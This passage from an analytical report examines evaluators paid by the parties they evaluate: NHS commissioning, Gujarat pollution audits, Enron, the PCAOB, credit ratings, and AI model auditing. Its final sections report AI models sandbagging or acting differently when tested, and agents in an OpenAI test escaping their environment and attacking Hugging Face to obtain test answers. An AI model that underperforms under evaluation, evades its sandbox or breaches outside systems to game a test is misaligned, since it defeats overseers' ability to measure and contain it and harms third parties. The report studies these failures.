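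The NHS market needed many people to write contracts, send invoices and check them. Estimates of the cost vary widely because they count different things. *Cost of the NHS Market (Again)* (2013), published by the Socialist Health Association, a campaign group, quotes a parliamentary report that put administration at about 5 per cent of health spending until the 1980s and about 12 per cent in 1997. An unpublished study by a team at York University later put management and administration pay at around 13.5 per cent of NHS spending, as "a very crude approximation".

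MPs rounded the York figure to 14 per cent when they discussed the costs of the split, and others then repeated it as the cost of the split itself. In a BMJ exchange, Paton's *Commissioning in the English NHS* applied it to the costs of commissioning, the NHS's word for purchasing. A correspondent replied that the figure covered management and administration pay throughout the NHS. Hospitals need managers under any system, and administrative costs had begun to rise in the 1980s, before the split.

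Narrower measures give much lower figures. The Department of Health's *Government Response to the Health Select Committee on Commissioning* (2010) puts management costs in the purchasing bodies and the regional authorities above them at £1.85 billion, an increase of more than 120 per cent since 2002–03. That was a little under 2 per cent of an NHS budget of about £100 billion, but it excludes hospitals' contracting costs. The department also cites a study that found a new system of fixed payments per treatment added administrative costs of about 0.2 per cent of the activity it covered. The full cost of the split was probably well below 14 per cent, but nobody had measured it properly, and MPs complained that senior officials could not supply the figures.

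The more damaging criticism was that purchasers achieved little. UK Parliament's *NHS commissioning '20 years of costly failure'* (2010) summarises the MPs' finding that purchasers were too passive and lacked the clinical knowledge to challenge hospitals. Repeated reorganisation and staff turnover made this worse. In *Should the NHS abolish the purchaser-provider split?* (Maynard and Dixon, 2016), the economist Alan Maynard, who had supported the original experiment, argued against the split because successive purchasing bodies had "not demonstrably improved performance". Michael Dixon, a family doctor, replied that the market could increase accountability if it had enough money and less red tape.

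HSJ, a magazine for health managers, accepted many of the MPs' complaints but thought that abolishing commissioning would be wrong in principle and waste money when the NHS needed to save it. The government that took office in 2010 agreed with the criticism of purchasers but kept the split, giving the purchasing to groups of family doctors.

Research on competition between hospitals helps explain why results varied. Carol Propper and colleagues found that in the 1990s, when purchasers could bargain over price, hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, because purchasers could easily see prices and waiting times but had little information on death rates. After 2006 the government fixed prices for many treatments, and several studies found that heart attack deaths fell faster where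 hospitals faced more competition. The King's Fund's *Understanding New Labour's market reforms* (2011) cautions that the evidence on these later reforms comes mainly from three years of full operation.

Several countries gave up the split. New Zealand abandoned its version in 2000, as Scott described. Scotland abolished its hospital trusts in 2004 and made health boards responsible for both planning and running care, and Wales followed in 2009. A 2014 comparison of the four UK health services found that none was consistently moving ahead of the others, despite their different structures. England softened the split in 2022 by creating boards that include both hospital representatives and the people who plan and fund hospital services.

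These reversals concerned money and management, and the countries still had outsiders inspect hospitals. Stafford Hospital in England shows why inspection cannot be left to purchasers. Between 2005 and 2009 patients there suffered severe neglect while managers concentrated on finances and targets, and the local purchaser did not stop it. In February 2008 the regulator of hospitals' finances and governance gave the trust that ran the hospital more independence, unaware that the separate quality regulator was worried about the trust's death rates. The quality regulator announced an investigation the following month. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, recommended in 2013 that one body regulate both finance and quality, for much the same reason Cunliffe later gave for merging the water regulators. The government kept them apart and told them to work together more closely.

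## Evaluators paid by those they evaluate: plants, accounts and credit ratings

A factory, a listed company or a city selling bonds can usually choose the outsider who checks it, unlike an English hospital, and it pays that outsider's fee. Under this client-pays model, the evaluator is a separate firm, unlike the Boeing engineers who certified their employer's aircraft, but it still depends on the client for income. The model is normal for company accounts, credit ratings and certificates for food or timber. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

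Evaluators are under pressure mainly because they want to be hired again next year. Suppose two laboratories offer to test a factory's waste water for the same price, and one of them failed three factories last year. A manager who expects to pass may not care which one does the test, but a manager who expects to fail will hire the more lenient laboratory, and the strict one will lose business. In Laffont and Martimort's model, a company has to offer a regulator a bribe for silence, whereas here the ordinary fee is enough. A manager who only wants the certificate also won't want to pay for careful sampling, so the lenient laboratory can sample less carefully and charge less than the strict one.

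### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

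The scheme had several of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. The board recertified every audit team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples, and the board made little use of their reports.

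Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
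2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

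Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of soot and dust from boilers fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| Readings just inside the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
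| According to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some auditors still understated pollution.

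Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. These auditors became much more accurate when they had a financial reason to be, which also counts against the view, held by some psychologists whom the researchers cite, that auditors cannot be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

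Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise in the share of readings that met the legal limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, gives a fall of 28 per cent in air and water pollutants, which makes the result sound broader than it was.

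Honest audits led the dirtiest plants to cut pollution most, because the board was most likely to act against them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could undo a higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would achieve less if auditors still wanted a reputation for leniency so that plants would rehire them. There is some evidence on two of the changes, though neither comparison was randomized. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, after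 falling steadily through the first year. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants. The experiment is good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for central payment alone, although people often cite it as support for that change.

Gujarat also had advantages that many other settings lack. A second team could measure the same pipe or chimney with the same equipment a few days later and compare the results. The state had 42 audit firms in the first year, and one could replace another without months of learning the business. The engineering colleges that repeated the readings were not competing for the plants' business. An auditor who values a bank's loans, by contrast, makes a judgement that may take years to prove right or wrong. For such work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time.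 They also warn that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start colluding with the auditors.

They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. According to J-PAL, the board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that prevents plants and officials from influencing who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

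India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a designated agency certifies auditors and monitors their performance. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service exam candidates, adds that auditors are assigned at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

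### Enron and the auditor that sold advice

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by almost $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. A month later Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after he had objected to the company's methods and Enron had complained about him.

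The client-pays problem gets worse when auditors also sell advice to the companies they audit. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors ask why. But as the law professor John Coffee pointed out, the company can punish a strict auditor by cancelling a consulting contract without anyone noticing.

The Enron case does not prove that the consulting caused the false accounts, since the audit fee of $25 million a year alone gave the auditor a strong reason to keep the client happy. Broader studies gave mixed results. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and consulting on computer systems, the type of consulting that had worried critics most. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected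 their accounts less often.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed several parts of the relationship.

- It barred auditors from selling their audit clients a list of other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit. Tax advice remained legal if the client's directors approved it.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to another after five years, though the firm can stay.
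- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts, hires the auditor and sets its fee.
- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and can fine firms or bar them from the work.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had testified that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require it.

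The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. For years some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection warned that a client might fail, and reported weaknesses in its financial controls, more often than auditors that were not. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, and that these had tended to do poorer work than the firms that stayed. The Act's effect on the accuracy of American accounts in general is harder to judge, because managers, directors and auditors all came under new rules at about the same time.

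Inspection also created a new opportunity for corruption. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. One source was a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak removed the kind of uncertainty that auditors faced in Gujarat, where they did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.

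### The audit board since 2025

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling also allowed the SEC to dismiss members without giving a reason. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The board's chair, Erica Williams, warned that the SEC would need years to rebuild a skilled inspection staff. The plan failed, but Williams resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

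The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and halved the pay of the board's chair (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts*, 2026). In November, the board set its 2027 budget at $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Most of the board's money comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, so the cuts save taxpayers little.

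In January 2026 the SEC replaced four of the PCAOB's five members (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back*, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent four decades at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects (Dnews, *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens*, 2026). He knows from experience how audits go wrong, but he may also see inspections as an audit partner does. It is unclear from his career which of these matters more.

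Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality control system. *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reports that on 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the standard on which this plan depends. The board's June proposal would have removed a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

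Reviewing a firm's systems can be justified because inspectors can open only a small fraction of the files, while one bad procedure can damage hundreds of audits. But Gujarat also used a system to control quality, with certificates and limits on workload, and 29 per cent of readings still falsely showed compliance. The colleges discovered this by repeating individual readings, which is closer to checking files than to reviewing a firm's procedures.

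The board has made other changes whose effects are not yet clear. In August it was preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026), in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*. Inspection reports published in August 2026 showed better results for the six largest firms (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). These results are a poor measure of audits in general, because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits and their choices change from year to year.

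### Rating agencies before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. For most of the twentieth century, agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. Around 1970 they began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual, and the default of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 made issuers more eager to pay for a reassuring grade.

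The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970 and 1974 respectively, so John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could compare their ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

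Standard & Poor's grades rose mainly for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, which is what a conflict of interest would produce. The higher grades were not necessarily wrong, because issuers who paid the agency may also have given it more information, some of it reassuring.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that competition made ratings worse, even though investors could turn to the more accurate agency. They studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from the mid-1990s to 2006. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies' grades rose and became worse at predicting default. They argue that an agency does less to protect its reputation when competitors will take much of the future business anyway. An issuer can also shop for a favorable rating more easily with three agencies than with two.

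Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang later disputed this, arguing that Fitch had grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. They found no effect of competition once they allowed for those differences. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore a reason to doubt that competition will solve the client-pays problem, but not firm proof that competition makes it worse.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer more direct evidence that the fee influences ratings. In one, an agency paid by issuers gave higher grades than an agency paid by investors, and the difference was larger where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In the other, which compared two teams within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients.

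Mortgage bonds showed how much damage could result when issuers paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, since the agencies' models, like most people's, did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices.

### When a good name is enough

The main defence of client payment is that evaluators sell credibility. If investors stop believing an auditor, companies will not pay for its signature, so an evaluator has a reason to be strict even with the client who pays. Client payment also puts the cost on the party that gains from the certificate and gives the evaluator easy access to records. The alternatives have their own conflicts. If investors pay for credit ratings, for example, those who already hold a bond do not want the agency to downgrade it.

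Suppose an audit firm can keep a client worth $2 million by overlooking a problem. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught, and would then lose $30 million in future profits, its expected loss is $3 million, so it does better to report the problem. But suppose the law requires every company to have an audit, and two-thirds of the firm's clients would stay after a scandal because they only need the signature. The expected loss then falls to $1 million, and the firm gains by overlooking the problem.

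An evaluator's reputation therefore protects the public best when errors come to light fairly often, when readers of the report can choose whether to rely on it, and when no single client matters much to the evaluator. The Gujarat audits did not meet the second condition. The board required them but hardly read them, so plants preferred auditors known for leniency over those known for accuracy. Mortgage bond ratings did not meet the first or third, because nearly all the errors surfaced in one crisis and a few investment banks brought the agencies much of their business.

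The threat of losing clients restrains an evaluator only if the person making the decisions is also the one who stands to lose. Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to be strict, but Enron was the most important client of the Houston partners who ran the account. When the scandal broke, clients deserted Andersen and the firm collapsed within a year. That punishment was as severe as the theory says it should be, but the threat of it had not prevented the false accounts.

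Reputation can also work well. Standard & Poor's applied a stricter standard than an older agency, A.M. Best, when it began competing with it to rate American insurers. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that strong insurers bought the second rating to distinguish themselves from weaker ones. These insurers wanted a strict evaluator because their customers could tell the two agencies apart.

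### What each remedy changes

| Question | A remedy | How it helps | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Random assignment | The client cannot hire a milder one | The evaluator may not know the client's business |
| Who pays? | A central pool with a fixed fee | The client cannot withhold the fee or bargain the work down | A fee set too low leaves work undone |
| Who re-checks? | Unannounced repeat tests | False reports become risky | Re-checkers may leak their plans or go easy |
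| Who is liable? | Lawsuits by people the report misled | A false report can cost more than the fee | Evaluators may refuse the work |
| Who can withdraw a licence? | A regulator of evaluators | One false report can cost every client | Regulators hesitate if few evaluators are left |

Changing who selects the evaluator addresses the incentive most directly, but the experience of English councils shows that it is not enough. From 2018 a non-profit company appointed the auditors of almost all English councils and set their fees, so councils could not choose a lenient firm. In 2020 a government-commissioned review by Tony Redmond found that the fees were at least 25 per cent too low. By the deadline in September 2023, auditors had finished about 1 per cent of that year's audits. Besides the low fees, a shortage of qualified auditors and tougher demands from the auditors' own regulator contributed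 to the delays.

Rotation limits how long one client can reward an evaluator. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation does little by itself, because the next client may also want leniency.

Changing how evaluators are paid does not remove the threat of dismissal if the companies they evaluate still choose them. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge an upfront fee for reviewing a mortgage bond, whether or not the issuer then used their rating. Issuers could no longer avoid paying an agency that reviewed their bond unfavorably, but they could still choose another one next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to such bonds. In the final law, Congress only asked the SEC to study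 the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

Re-checking works best where someone can repeat the test. Where the evaluator has made a judgement, a second expert can examine the evidence and reasoning but may simply disagree, which makes it harder to punish anyone. The PCAOB has had this difficulty since it opened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless proposes an "auditor of auditors" for artificial intelligence modelled on the PCAOB.

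Liability gives an evaluator something to lose even if its clients are satisfied, but it can also stop the market. In July 2010, Congress exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the documents used to sell bonds, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Rules for some asset-backed bonds required these documents to include ratings, so sales froze until the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen has proposed a gentler version, in which companies insure their accounts against error and the insurer chooses and pays the auditor. The insurer would lose money if a lenient audit missed errors, so this change would address selection, payment and liability together. The insurer would still need enough information about past errors to price the insurance.

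Withdrawing an evaluator's licence is the harshest penalty, and the threat is most believable where there are many evaluators. Gujarat could have decertified one audit firm and assigned its plants to another. After Andersen's collapse, only four large audit firms remained, and the biggest companies had few alternatives. In 2005, when KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, American prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of prosecuting the firm, which might have destroyed it.

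## AI: who develops, who evaluates and who deploys

In early 2026, outside evaluation of AI models was largely voluntary, whereas listed companies must have an auditor, even if they can choose a lenient one. The same company may train a model, set the thresholds for treating it as dangerous, run the tests, decide whether to release it, and let its own staff use it before any customer does. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that these companies also decide which failures matter and what the public learns about them. Both writers are campaigning for licensed private verifiers, but the industry's own account is similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, internal teams assess a model's risks, and developers bring in outsiders when they expect useful results.

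The table shows the usual division of work from late 2025 to August 2026. It leaves out the access agreements that some developers made later. METR, a non-profit, did some of the outside testing of AI models.

| Job | Who usually does it | What outsiders do | For whom | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Developer | Nothing | – | – |
| Setting safety thresholds | Developer | Grade the published ones | The public | Publicity |
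| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developer | Test some models, rarely for more than a few weeks | A government or the developer | Report results, within agreed limits |
| Reviewing the safety argument | Developer | Have reviewed a few | Developer | Give an opinion |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Nothing | – | – |
| Using the model internally | Developer | Rarely see it | – | – |
| Investigating accidents | Developer | Examined part of one in July 2026 | Developer | Publish findings, but not demand evidence |

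Regulators in some places can penalise a developer that breaks its legal duties, but none of these evaluators can stop a release. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them. But most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to see the next model early so, like the auditors in Gujarat, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

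### Provider, deployer and notified body

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the seller is the provider. Brundage and colleagues use "deploy" more broadly, to include making a model available to customers. OpenAI, which is ChatGPT's provider under the Act, also deploys it in their sense.

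A notified body is a testing organisation that a national authority has approved to check certain systems before sale. It can refuse to issue a certificate, and can suspend or withdraw one it has issued, so it is an evaluator with some of a regulator's power. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so the client-pays problem applies here too.

Few AI systems will need a notified body, even once all the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

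| Kind of AI | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Systems that identify people by their faces or bodies | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise, normally a notified body |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | The provider |
| AI inside a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |
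| Large general-purpose models | The provider. The European Commission can evaluate them itself later |

An outside body may therefore have to examine a small program in a heart monitor, but not the most capable general-purpose model. A voluntary EU code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers who sign it agree to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

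### When a customer changes the model

Under the Act, a deployer can become a provider. For example, a recruitment firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duty to check it. The chatbot's maker must help by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A firm also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

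Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the changed model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵, far more than most customers could afford. But computing power is a poor guide to danger here. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to be able to train models on their own data because this can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss. A customer with the same access could also bring out these abilities, and would usually stay well below the threshold.

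Building a product on an unchanged model can also change the risk. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when a product breaks the request into many small steps and gives the model tools. Conversely, a risky model can be safe inside a product with strict controls. Evaluators therefore have to assess both the model and the product. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of the product's maker is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

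### What an audit could establish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed what they call "frontier AI auditing", where "frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Auditors with deep, secure access to confidential information would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from it.

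Advocates of company-wide AI audits argue that a correct verdict on one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal version with wider permissions. It may relax a filter a week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

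The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can find | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
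| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

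At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a much weaker finding than that the model cannot help. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would be suitable for verifying an agreement between the United States and China, for example.

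Auditors could look for a hidden training run by comparing the computing power a company owns with the work it reports. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days of computing over 90 days. If its records of training, testing and customer use add up to 8.1 million, the other 900,000 might be repairs and idle time, or 10,000 chips might have spent the whole period training an undeclared model. To tell the difference, auditors need logs that the company cannot secretly alter. Such logs are technically difficult to produce, and at the lower levels auditors would have to trust the company's figures.

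The plan is weakest on how auditors are paid. The auditor's fee must come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above. The independence rules are therefore lightest at AAL-1, where the auditor also relies most on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers and a regulator-run pool as possible payers, but recommend no model because they find little evidence on the alternatives. Repeat checks, which were part of the Gujarat reform, could be useful at AAL-1 too.

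Some of the plan's lessons from other industries are familiar, such as the danger of letting Boeing's employees certify Boeing's work. Food safety and product testing suggest checking at several stages. Financial auditing is more of a warning, because auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, yet the public tends to believe a clean audit means there was none.

AI evaluation may be most similar to penetration testing, in which a company hires skilled attackers to break into its computers. A successful break-in shows that the defences are inadequate, but if the hired attackers fail, a better-funded attacker might still get in. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same limit, since the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the evaluator finds.

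Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision, because governments struggle to pay and keep the necessary experts. Private evaluators have failed before, as Arthur Andersen and the credit rating agencies did, so the plan depends heavily on the quality of the supervision.

### How much an evaluator may see

Assurance levels describe how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the auditing plan, propose three levels of access for evaluators, because the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it exactly.

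| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions with fewer safeguards | An outline of training and internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Also see how probable each next word was, and train the model further | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 |
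| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full test reports and detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 |

Seeing probabilities is useful because some dangerous answers are rare. If a model gives an answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can estimate that probability directly, at least if the answer is short.

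Deeper access does not make up for a lack of time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access also makes it easier to steal trade secrets or misuse the model, although developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is achievable now. They match their access levels to the code's standards, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

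The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessment. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, challenge its conclusions with their own methods, or supplement its staff, as when biologists help design a test. This last use is closer to consulting than to independent evaluation. The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to challenge its conclusions if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, which would be functional separation at most.

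The Forum says that outside assessment complements a developer's internal work but doesn't replace it, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. At AAL-3, auditors could examine anything. The Forum's limit protects trade secrets, but it also restricts what assessors can discover if the developer decides what they need.

### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

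Nuclear and aviation regulators also struggled to match the industry's experts, but they were large organisations compared with AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Developers also have far more computing power for running tests. Freedman and Hadfield argue that outside organisations already have much of the necessary talent, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. They may be right about the talent for basic audits, but there would not be enough auditors if every frontier developer asked for the highest assurance levels.

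Evaluators also lack agreed standards. A laboratory testing water for lead has a legal limit and an accepted method of measurement. AI evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score. The developer may also update the model during the test. Re-checking is therefore less effective than it was in Gujarat, because a different result from a second evaluator does not show that the first was careless.

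A model may also respond to signs of a test by giving safer answers or by performing below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception may have been a response to being tested. An AI developer could therefore publish misleading results while being completely honest, whereas honest managers could have prevented Southern Water's misleading samples. Access to a model's written reasoning or internal workings may expose some of these cases.

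Certifying a model just before release protects people only from dangers that begin with release. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and the tests themselves can cause harm.

### Accidents during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says it switched off safeguards it uses for the public to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

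The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator that examined only models intended for release would have missed it. The EU's AI Act probably has this gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were. Staff rebuilt the affected system and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The FAA had much the same failure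 of internal communication before the 737 MAX crashes.

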